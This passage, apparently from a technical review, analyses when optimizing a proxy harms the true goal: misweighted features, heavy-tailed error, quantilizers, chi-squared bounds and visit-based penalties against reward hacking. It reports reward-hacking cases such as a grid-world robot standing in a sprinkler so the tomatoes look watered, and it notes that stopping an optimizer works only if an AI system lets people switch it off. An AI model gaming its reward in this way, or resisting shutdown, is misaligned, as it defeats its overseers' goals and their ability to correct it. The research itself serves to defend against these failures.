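### Including every feature with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every feature of the goal can still weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase in every feature the goal includes but trade them off at different rates than the goal does. It assumes that the feasible states are bounded, and looks at the Pareto frontier, the states where no feature can rise without another falling. Fully optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to a goal value of η or less if and only if at least one state on the frontier has a goal value that low.

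One of their examples is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose goal depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy can rise with both and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and ignores satisfaction completely.

In the two-feature example, the worst states on the frontier are the corners, worth 4.25. A proxy that includes both features can do as badly as one that leaves y out, but only if its weights are very wrong. With M = wx + y, full optimization ends at the same corner as M = x only if w is at least 19. With w = 3, it ends at x = 3.91 and y = 2.32, for a goal value of 6.23, which is 0.42 below the best possible. In this example, then, a rough weight for beauty is far better than none. Cross and colleagues say that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

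### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss several remedies, assuming compactness, that G is concave, that C is convex, and that both are smooth. One remedy is to hold the omitted features constant. If the proxy is the goal with those features fixed at their present values, any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in the goal. Starting from (3, 3), the optimizer would raise x to 3.58 and stop, with a goal value of 6.58. But someone has to check that the omitted features haven't changed, which is difficult if nobody can measure them and even harder if nobody has listed them.

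Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it always includes the features with the highest sensitivities. This fails if the optimizer can be wasteful. It could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue and still raise its proxy. If this can happen, the best policy is to switch the optimizer off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. They prove that small steps that raise the proxy then also raise the goal, because the optimizer moves resources from features where they do less good to features where they do more. The guarantee holds only for small steps, so the optimizer must move slowly enough for people to replace the proxy before it goes out of date.

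In the recommender example, a feature's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest features have the highest sensitivity. Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 2 each, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7. Revenue and quality are then the right features to optimize, which helps explain why a crude engagement metric can work well at first. When revenue and quality overtake diversity, the designers should add diversity to the proxy, and if well-being becomes the scarcest feature, they should add that too.

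If the proxy can include only two features, the guarantee no longer holds once the three highest sensitivities are equal. This can happen before the optimizer reaches the best state. For example, with three features at 4.5 and well-being at 6.26, the total is 19.76 instead of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies to reach the best state. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive features, and the optimizer holds all the others constant.

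This remedy requires people to measure, or at least rank, the sensitivity of every feature in each new state. In the recommender example, they would need to know the level of community well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. Neth objects that if we could measure every feature, it isn't clear why we would need a proxy. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because occasional measurement can be practical where continuous measurement isn't. A company could survey well-being once a year and use clicks in between, provided that the system changes little within a year. The remedy doesn't help with features that nobody can measure at all.

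### Stopping when the goal falls

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when the goal starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This doesn't require anyone to measure individual features or sensitivities, or even the level of the goal. People need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. (With more information about the proxy's error, it is sometimes possible to calculate a stopping point in advance.)

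Stopping at the first sign of decline works well in the two-feature example. It gives a goal value of 6.58 from (3, 3), close to the maximum of 6.64, and 6 from (2, 2). But an observer who starts from (3, 3) and notices the decline only when x has risen from 3.58 to 4 has lost the whole gain. If the starting point is already on the frontier with x greater than y, the goal falls from the first step, and stopping can only limit the loss.

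Neth acknowledges that it is hard to observe whether the goal is rising or falling. If the goal depends on things nobody can measure, people may not notice that it is falling, and the damage may show up only years later. They also need to know why it is falling. A school's pupils may be doing worse because of exam preparation or because a local factory has closed, and in the second case stopping the preparation could make them do even worse. When the optimizer is an AI system, the strategy also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

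## Does error in the proxy average out or take over?

Even a proxy that covers every part of the goal contains some chance error, such as a pupil's luck with the questions on a test. If the error is independent of the goal, meaning that good and bad outcomes are equally likely to have any given error, selecting for a high proxy score can't lower the average goal value below where it started. As selection gets stronger, the average may keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall back to its starting value, depending mainly on how likely very large errors are. If the error depends on the goal, selection can push the average below its starting value.

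*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gives a short proof of the floor. If the error is fixed at x, an outcome passes the threshold M ≥ t exactly when G ≥ t − x, and requiring a minimum G can't lower the average G. This holds for every x, so it holds for all the passing outcomes together. The floor also applies to best-of-n and to maximization under a KL limit, because both multiply each outcome's probability by a factor that never falls as M rises. This is equivalent to picking a threshold at random and then selecting on it. In the four-outcome example, net harm was possible only because the worst outcome had the one large error.

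### Gaussian error

Suppose that understanding in a school has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, that exam errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and that both are Gaussian. Write μ for the mean of G and let

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

which is 100/125 = 0.8 here. To find the expected goal value at a given score, look at what remains of G after subtracting a fraction k of the score: R = (G − μ) − k(M − μ). Its covariance with M is Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so R averages zero at every score, and therefore

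E[G | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ).

If μ = 0, the expected goal value is km, a fixed fraction of the score. A pupil who scores 85 has an expected understanding of 80, and the other 5 points are luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The fraction is the same at every score, so the error never takes over. The best scorer out of 100 pupils averages 88.0 on the exam and 82.4 in understanding. In the accounting identity, the proxy gains 28.0 points, of which 22.4 are a gain in the goal and 5.6 are growth in the mean error. If we could observe understanding directly and pick the best pupil, that pupil's understanding would average 85.1.

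### The optimizer's curse

The highest-scoring option tends to have an inflated score, an effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three job candidates are equally good, and each has an interview score with an unbiased Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores will average 0.85 above the candidates' true quality.

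The same thing happens when the candidates differ in quality. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score is right on average. Since the winner can't be better than the best candidate, its score is, on average, at least as high as its true quality.

Choosing the winner still makes sense because, in the exam example, the top scorer has the highest expected understanding. The inflated score causes trouble when someone compares it with an outside standard, for example to decide whether any candidate is worth the salary.

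Choosing the highest score can be a mistake when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one pupil gets 85 on a short quiz whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, and another gets 80 on the full exam. For the quiz, k is 0.5, so the first pupil's expected understanding is 72.5, while the second pupil's is 76. Smith and Winkler recommended correcting each estimate this way before comparing options. The correction requires some idea of how large each error is likely to be.

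### When a higher score never lowers the expected goal

The expectation E[G | M = m] never falls as m rises, whatever the distribution of G, if and only if the density f of the error is log-concave, meaning that the graph of log f never curves upward.

To see why, suppose G can take only two values, g₁ < g₂. After seeing a score of m, the odds in favor of g₂ are the original odds multiplied by

f(m − g₂) / f(m − g₁).

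The logarithm of this ratio is log f(m − g₂) − log f(m − g₁), the difference in log density between two points a fixed distance apart. Both points move right as m rises, and the difference never falls, whichever pair g₁ < g₂ we choose, if and only if log f is concave. In that case, a higher score never reduces the odds of a higher value of G against a lower one, so the expected value of G can't fall, however many values G can take. If log f curves upward somewhere, the odds of the better value fall over some range of scores for some pair g₁ and g₂.

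Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom used it to define when one piece of news is more favorable than another. In one of his models, good news about a firm's prospects always raises its share price.

Gaussian, uniform, logistic, exponential and Laplace errors are all log-concave. Every log-concave density has a light tail, but a light tail alone doesn't guarantee that raising the threshold raises the expected goal. Suppose half the pupils in a school have an understanding of 60 and half 70. One pupil in ten, regardless of understanding, has seen a leaked exam paper and gains 20 points, and all scores also vary by about a point. A threshold of 65 selects nearly all the better pupils plus the weaker ones who saw the leak, for an average understanding of 69.1. A threshold of 75 selects only pupils who saw the leak, and their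 average is 65, the same as the whole school's. At 85 the average is 70, because the weaker pupils only reach about 80 even with the leak. The error is independent of understanding and has a light tail, but its density has two peaks, so the expected goal rises, falls and rises again as the threshold goes up.

### Three errors compared

Suppose G is 0 or 1 at even odds. The probability that G = 1 after a score of m is

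f(m − 1) / (f(m − 1) + f(m)).

With standard Gaussian error, the odds are e^(m − 1/2), which grows without limit as m increases. With Laplace error of scale 1, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), the odds rise until m = 1 and then stay at e, or about 2.72 to 1. With standard Cauchy error, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), the odds are (1 + m²)/(1 + (m − 1)²), which peaks near m = 1.62 and then falls toward even.

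| Score m | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.505 |

A score of 100 requires an error of 100 if G = 0 and an error of 99 if G = 1. Under the Gaussian distribution, an error of 100 is far less likely than an error of 99, so the score is strong evidence for G = 1. The two errors are almost equally likely under the Cauchy distribution, so there the score provides almost no evidence about G.

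With Cauchy error, the best selection threshold is t = 1, which keeps 37.5% of outcomes, two-thirds of them with G = 1. A threshold of 100 keeps only 0.32% of outcomes, and 50.25% of those have G = 1. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case because it has no mean, but the share with G = 1 also falls back toward one half as the threshold rises when errors follow a Student's t distribution with finite variance.

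### When the gain disappears

Thomas and Kwa found general conditions for the Cauchy pattern. They assume that G and ξ are independent and that G has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge, and not because both are fairly large. Log-normal and power-law errors are subexponential. The goal's upper tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1,

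xᵖ · P(G > x) / P(ξ > x) → 0 as x grows.

Then E[G | M ≥ t] returns to E[G] as the threshold t rises. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic", meaning that the whole gain disappears, though G is on average no worse than before selection.

The linear factor comes from the rare outcomes that pass the threshold t because their goal value G is itself above t. They make up roughly P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) of the outcomes that pass, so they add about t·P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) to the average goal value. This contribution goes to zero as t grows only if their share shrinks faster than 1/t.

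Statisticians studying outliers had reached a similar result decades earlier. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and credit Philip Dawid with establishing conditions for it in 1973. Dawid studied how to estimate an unknown quantity when one measurement is far out of line with everything else. If the measurement error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the prior distribution (what the statistician believed beforehand), beliefs return to the prior as the outlier becomes more extreme. The Cauchy example is a case of this, with G as the unknown quantity and M as the measurement. The effect protects a statistician from faulty readings, but it is a problem for an optimizer, which deliberately looks for extreme readings even though they carry no information about G.

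Andrade and O'Hagan give conditions that are easier to check. Suppose the error density is smooth and well-behaved and falls off like x^(−ρ). Beliefs return to the prior if the density of G is light-tailed or falls off like x^(−c) with c > ρ + 1. For power laws, this is the same gap in the tails that Thomas and Kwa require. Andrade and O'Hagan also cite Pericchi and Smith's work on Laplace errors, which shows that the outlier keeps some influence however extreme it becomes. This is why the probability in the Laplace column stays at 0.73 instead of returning to 0.5. *Modelling conflicting information* (2012) later extended the theory to subexponential distributions.

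### When the goal keeps rising

Thomas and Kwa also proved that E[G | M ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases if the error's tail falls so fast that P(ξ > x + 1)/P(ξ > x) tends to zero. This holds for any goal that is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper limit. Gaussian and bounded errors meet the tail condition, and Gao and colleagues had already proved the result for them.

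For any level c, however high, an outcome with G below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while an outcome with G above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so nearly all the outcomes that pass have G of at least c.

This theorem doesn't cover errors with exactly exponential tails, because their ratio of probabilities converges to a positive number. Laplace error is log-concave, so if G is standard Gaussian and the error is Laplace with scale 1, the expected goal never falls as the score rises, but it levels off at 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out a similar case, with G uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. When an exponential error exceeds a given level, the average excess is the same whatever the level, so beyond a certain threshold, further selection doesn't change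 the distribution of G. If the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the average goal value levels off at about 0.999, close to its maximum of 1.

When both tails follow power laws, with the density of G falling off like x^(−γ) and the error's like x^(−β), the result depends on γ − β. If the difference is greater than 1, the average goal value returns to its starting point. If it is between 0 and 1, the average grows without limit even though the error has the heavier tail. In that case, most survivors are ordinary outcomes with a huge error, but a few have goal values high enough to keep raising the average.

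El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the correlation between M and G among top scorers becomes negative whenever γ − β is between 0 and 2. This seems to be a mistake when γ − β is below 1, because the constant in their formula changes sign there. With β = 4 and γ = 4.5, the formula gives a positive correlation, which fits a goal that keeps growing.

A theorem about the limit doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with β = 3.5 and γ = 7, the goal suffers only when selection keeps fewer than about one outcome in four million, so a company that picks the best of 1,000 designs would not see the decline.

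### Errors that depend on the goal

It is reasonable to assume that a proxy's error is independent of the goal when the error comes from which questions happen to come up in an exam, but much less so for a reward model, whose errors depend on what is in the answer. If a proxy has an upper limit but can overstate the goal by any amount, its error can't be independent of the goal. For example, if a safety score can't exceed 100 but accidents can be arbitrarily bad, the score can overstate safety by an enormous amount only when the outcome is terrible.

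Error that depends on quality sometimes helps. Suppose a paper's citation count is its quality multiplied by luck. Good papers then have larger errors, because luck multiplies a larger number. Andrade and O'Hagan analyze this structure and show that an extreme reading keeps some of its influence. For example, suppose quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the density of luck falls off like x⁻³. As the citation count grows, the probability that quality is 2 tends to 0.8. If the same luck were added to quality instead, that probability would return to 0.5.

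Making a proxy more accurate for some outcomes can lower the expected goal at high scores. Suppose the goal is a standard Gaussian and the error is an independent, mean-zero Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The expected goal at a proxy score of 10 is then 10/5 = 2. If the error is removed from every outcome with a goal value above 1, the expected goal at a score of 10 falls to 0.55, and it stays below 1 at all higher scores. This happens because outcomes with goal values above 1 now score 10 only if their goal value is 10, which is very rare, while the other outcomes can still reach 10 through error.

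A proxy can be unbiased at every level of the goal and still cause unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of G, but has a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected outcomes falls without limit. Thomas and Kwa give a similar construction, in which very bad outcomes have huge errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of these outcomes score too low to be selected, while the other half fill the top of the ranking. Selecting on a proxy can therefore be unsafe even if its error averages zero among good and bad outcomes separately.

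Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case where the goal can't go below zero. G has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error tends to be larger when G is smaller. Taken over all outcomes, the error follows a power law with density proportional to x^(−b) above some minimum η. For high thresholds m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1),

so the goal falls toward its minimum of zero. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 20 leaves an average goal value of about 0.0025.

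They point out that, surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail (a larger b). But this comparison holds the threshold m fixed, and fewer outcomes reach that threshold when the tail is lighter. The fraction of outcomes above m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so under very strict selection the average goal value is roughly equal to the fraction kept, and b makes little difference if that fraction is held fixed.

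El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across the 100,000 versions of the algorithm they drew, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539. They caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the top scorer on a proxy can do badly on the goal even when the two have a correlation of 0.8.

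### Weak, strong and benign forms

The two papers define the forms of Goodhart's law differently.

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang: correlation of M and G among top scorers | Majka and El-Mhamdi: average goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No separate category | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero |
| Weak | Close to zero | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
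| Strong | Negative | Falls to its minimum |

The definitions can disagree about the same case. With a goal uniform between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the average goal value rises, then falls back to where it started. They call this strong because the correlation among top scorers becomes negative, reaching about −0.5 in the worst cases. It is weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition. Independent error can never be strong by this definition as long as the goal varies, because the average goal value can't end below where it started. This definition is more useful for deciding whether to optimize, because it depends on what happens to the goal.

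The Gaussian case shows why correlation is a poor guide, because it can fall as selection gets stricter even while the average result improves. In the school where k = 0.8, the correlation between scores and understanding is 0.89 among all pupils, 0.64 among the top 10% of scorers and 0.53 among the top 1%. Average understanding rises across the same groups, from 60 to 75.7 to 83.8. The correlation falls because the top scorers' marks are close together, while their understanding at any given mark varies as much as it does among all pupils. Similarly, height predicts little about who wins among professional basketball players, although being tall helped all of them become professionals.

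This is the benign case, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's proof allows goal and error to depend on each other as long as they are jointly Gaussian. With variances a for the goal and b for the error, and covariance c between them,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for high thresholds, while the correlation among survivors shrinks in proportion to 1/m. They assume a > b, but the goal grows whenever a + c is positive, which simply means that M and G are positively correlated before optimization. They also conclude from their results that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light. That is too broad, because the example in which the proxy became more accurate for excellent outcomes has light tails too, and its expected goal stops growing. What protects the goal is the jointly Gaussian shape, in which the relationship between proxy and goal is the same straight line everywhere.

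As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of outcomes, where r is the correlation between M and G before selection. With r = 0.9, that is about half of all outcomes, and keeping only the top 1% would require r = 0.99995. The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal with power-law error, and it is far too cautious elsewhere. In the Gaussian school, r is 0.89, and selecting the top 1% raises average understanding by almost 24 points.

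A high correlation can also mislead. In the school with the leaked exam paper, raising the threshold from 65 to 75 lowers passing pupils' average understanding from 69.1 to 65. Yet among those who pass at 75, the correlation between score and understanding is 0.98, because the leak added the same 20 points to each of their scores.

A better test compares the outcomes right at the threshold with the average outcome above it. Raising the threshold slightly removes the outcomes at M = t, so the average goal value rises if they are worse than that average and falls if they are better. In the Cauchy example, both groups have a two-thirds chance of G = 1 at t = 1, which is why that threshold is the best one. A college could apply the test by following up the students it barely admitted. If they do better than its average student, its admissions threshold is too high.

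None of these results limits how far the optimizer may move from the reference distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a limit on KL divergence doesn't remove the problem of heavy tails. These results also assume that the error's distribution is known, including its far tail, where a tester has few or no observations.

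## What can be guaranteed beyond the region where the proxy was tested?

Test data alone guarantee nothing about outcomes that the tests didn't cover. Suppose a company tests a proxy M on outcomes that score from 0 to 10 and finds that the goal G equals M every time. G might equal M everywhere, or it might equal M only up to 10 and then fall by one point for each further point of M, so that G = 20 − M. A larger test over the same range would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

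A guarantee therefore needs either an assumption about the untested outcomes or a limit on how far the optimizer moves toward them.

### What an assumption about shape adds

Suppose the goal is

G(m) = m − m²/40

and testers have seen only scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. Over that range the goal always rises with the proxy, and the correlation between them is 0.996. The best-fitting straight line predicts a goal value of about 45 at m = 60. The actual value there is −30, because the goal peaks at m = 20 and then falls faster and faster.

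Knowing how quickly the goal's slope can fall would have prevented this mistake. Let s be the goal's slope at the edge of the tested range, and suppose the slope never falls by more than κ (kappa) per point of proxy. At a distance d past the edge, the slope is at least s − κd, so the goal keeps rising for at least another s/κ points. In the example, the slope is 1 − m/20 and the edge is at m = 10, so s = 0.5 and κ = 0.05. The goal must then rise for another 10 points, up to m = 20. It also can't drop below its value at the edge until 2s/κ points past the edge, at m = 30. Knowing only s and κ, we can't guarantee more than this, because the goal in the example stops rising at exactly m = 20 and returns to its edge value at exactly m = 30.

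The guarantee requires κ, the limit on how fast the slope can fall, to hold in the untested region. A goal could follow a straight line up to 10 and bend sharply at 11, so κ has to come from other knowledge, such as the chemistry of a drug whose dose is being raised. If κ is set too low and the slope can actually fall by 0.1 per point, the safe distance is 5 points instead of 10.

Another possible assumption is a cap on the proxy's error. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, consider a language model that receives a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer of H tokens. If no token's reward is ever wrong by more than ε, the total error always lies between −Hε and Hε, so by the accounting identity

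gain in G ≥ gain in M − 2Hε.

This guarantee holds however far the optimizer moves. But with 500 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the error could cancel 10 points of proxy gain. The cap also has to hold even for nonsense strings that no tester would think to try. Laidlaw and colleagues reject assumptions of this kind because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy can differ from the goal by any amount in some states.

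### Capping how much likelier an outcome can become

The alternative is to keep the optimizer within the support of the reference distribution P, meaning the outcomes that P gives some probability. Let h(x) be any measure of harm that is never negative, and suppose optimization makes no outcome more than c times as likely as before. Then

E_Q[h] = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · h(x) ≤ c · E_P[h],

so average harm can grow at most c-fold. The proxy doesn't appear in this bound at all. It could be badly wrong, or an adversary could have designed it, and the bound would still hold.

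For best-of-n, c = n. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100,000, choosing the best of 50 answers can't raise that rate above one in 2,000, however the reward model scores them.

The quantilizer, an optimizer Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, offers the same kind of protection. It uses threshold selection, drawing an outcome at random from the top fraction q of P by proxy score, so c = 1/q.

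A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score possible under its cap, because it gives the highest-scoring outcomes all the probability the cap allows, then moves down the ranking until the probability runs out. For example, a quantilizer with q = 1% and best-of-100 both have a cap of 100, but the quantilizer's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of proxy scores, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

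The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of harm under P. If 1% of outcomes were harmful, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 tests. A developer with 300 clean tests therefore can't rule out a harm rate of 1%, and with a cap of 100, that rate would allow harm in up to 100% of outcomes after optimization. The caps also multiply when the optimizer chooses repeatedly. A robot that takes the best of 10 options at each of five steps can make some sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely, so selecting once among whole plans is much safer.

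### Using the spread of the error

A cap on harm doesn't show whether the goal improves. For that we need to bound the growth in mean error, which equals

E_Q[ξ] − E_P[ξ] = E_P[(Q/P − 1) · (ξ − E_P[ξ])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The root mean square of Q/P − 1 is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and that of the other factor is σ_ξ, the standard deviation of the error under P. So

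gain in G ≥ gain in M − σ_ξ · √χ²(Q‖P).

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the chi-squared divergence is (n−1)²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. The table shows the bound for the school whose exam errors have a standard deviation of 5 and whose scores have a standard deviation of 11.2.

| n | Proxy gain | Largest possible growth in error | Guaranteed goal gain | Actual goal gain |
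|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 35.1 | −7.1 | 22.4 |

The guaranteed gain is highest at about n = 9 and disappears just above n = 50, although the actual gain keeps growing. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for any relationship between error and goal, including the worst one, where the outcomes with the largest errors become the most likely. In the school, error and understanding are independent, but someone who knows only σ_ξ can't rely on that.

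σ_ξ must also be the true standard deviation, not an estimate from a sample. In the four-outcome example it is 0.95, all of it due to outcome D, so a tester whose sample missed D would estimate it as zero and conclude that any amount of optimization was safe.

### Correlated proxies

The error M − G makes sense only if the proxy and the goal are on the same scale, but average speed and commuting time are not. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use r, the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy. Their definition of a proxy requires r to be positive.

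The relevant distributions here are occupancy measures, which are a policy's visit counts scaled to add up to 1. Let P be the occupancy measure of the base policy and Q that of the new policy, and let σ_M and σ_G be the standard deviations of proxy and goal under P. If the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, then

(gain in G)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in M)/σ_M − √((1 − r²)·χ²(Q‖P))].

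The proof applies the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized goal, instead of to the error. This difference has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under P.

The guarantee is positive only if the proxy's gain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². For best-of-n with Gaussian proxy scores, this requires a correlation above 0.21 when n = 2, above 0.67 when n = 10 and above 0.93 when n = 100. Even with a very good proxy, the guarantee stays positive only under moderate selection.

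Calculating r requires some measurements of the goal. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if a learned reward's mean squared error under P is at most a fraction ε of the goal's variance. Reward learning therefore produces a correlated proxy when its error is small on the base policy's own behavior.

The theorem leads to a training objective: maximize the average proxy score minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_M√(1 − r²). Any policy that beats the base policy on this penalized score also beats it on the goal. If no policy does, the designer keeps the base policy. This can happen even when a better policy exists. For every r between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment where some policy is better than the base policy on both proxy and goal, without visiting anything new, but the guarantee is never positive.

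Chatbot developers usually penalize KL divergence instead, which rises only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Suppose optimization raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ratio of 10,000. This adds 0.01 × log(10,000), or 0.09 nats, to the KL divergence, so a KL penalty would barely change. It adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence. If the proxy overstates that one outcome by 1,000 points and is right about everything else, σ_ξ is 1 and the mean error grows by 10, almost exactly as much as the chi-squared bound allows.

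### Penalties on actions and penalties on visits

The usual penalty also compares only what the two policies do in each state, not which states they end up in, so it can miss large differences that build up from small changes in action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the base policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

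They prove that no penalty on action probabilities can solve this in general. The result covers every divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every way of scaling it. In their construction, the policy can move from a good state to a bad one but not back, and the proxy swaps the values of these two states. The proxy gives the correct values for two other states, where the policy spends enough time to keep the overall correlation at r.

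Suppose the base policy moves to the bad state with 1% probability per step, and a new policy raises this to 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from 50% to 67%, but the action probabilities in the good state change by only 0.004 nats. As the discount factor approaches 1, the change in actions becomes too small for any fixed penalty to outweigh the proxy's gain.

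For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the chatbot's actions don't affect which prompts it receives. They are no longer equivalent for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions affect its later inputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. One was the traffic simulator where unrestrained training led cars to block the on-ramps. In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out political drawbacks. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true objective. In a simple grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the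 tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the median score on the true objective over five training runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
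| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions prevented most of that damage, but they achieved essentially nothing in the pandemic simulator and left the diabetes patients slightly worse off than under the base policy. Penalties on visits improved on the base policy in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ.

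The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. On the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between the KL runs. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty that counted only visits to states, not actions. So what the penalty measures seems to matter more than which divergence it uses.

These figures also somewhat overstate how well every method would do in practice. For each kind of penalty, the table shows results at the strength that did best on the true objective, and a designer who can't measure the goal can't choose the strength that way. The penalties on visits are estimates, since nobody can calculate the occupancy measures of a large environment exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's, and infer the density ratio from its output.

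### Preparing for the worst possible goal

A correlation of r is compatible with many different goals. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. They consider every goal that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and find the lowest value that any of them gives to a policy. If m is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the worst case is

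(gain in G)/σ_G = r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

This is the exact minimum, so it is never below the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For example, with r = 0.9, m = 1 and χ² = 2, it guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.43. However, when the proxy gain is above zero, both expressions are positive exactly when m² > (1 − r²)·χ². The robust method can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only for policies that the older bound already certifies.

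In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues compared their method with the chi-squared penalty on visits. The worst-case rows below are in standard deviations of the goal under the reference policy.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| True objective, chi-squared penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
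| True objective, robust method | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, chi-squared penalty | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Worst case, robust method | −268 | −63.3 | −1.71 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

In all five environments, the robust method had a better worst case and beat the reference policy on the true objective. The chi-squared penalty still did better on the true objective in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot, as one would expect if the true objective is less adverse than the worst case, but it fell below the reference policy in the pandemic simulator.

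But none of the policies in this table is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, while the reference policy's worst case is zero because it has no proxy gain and no divergence. By the robust method's own objective, not training at all would have been better. Evidently, either training missed a policy better than the reference, or no such policy exists.

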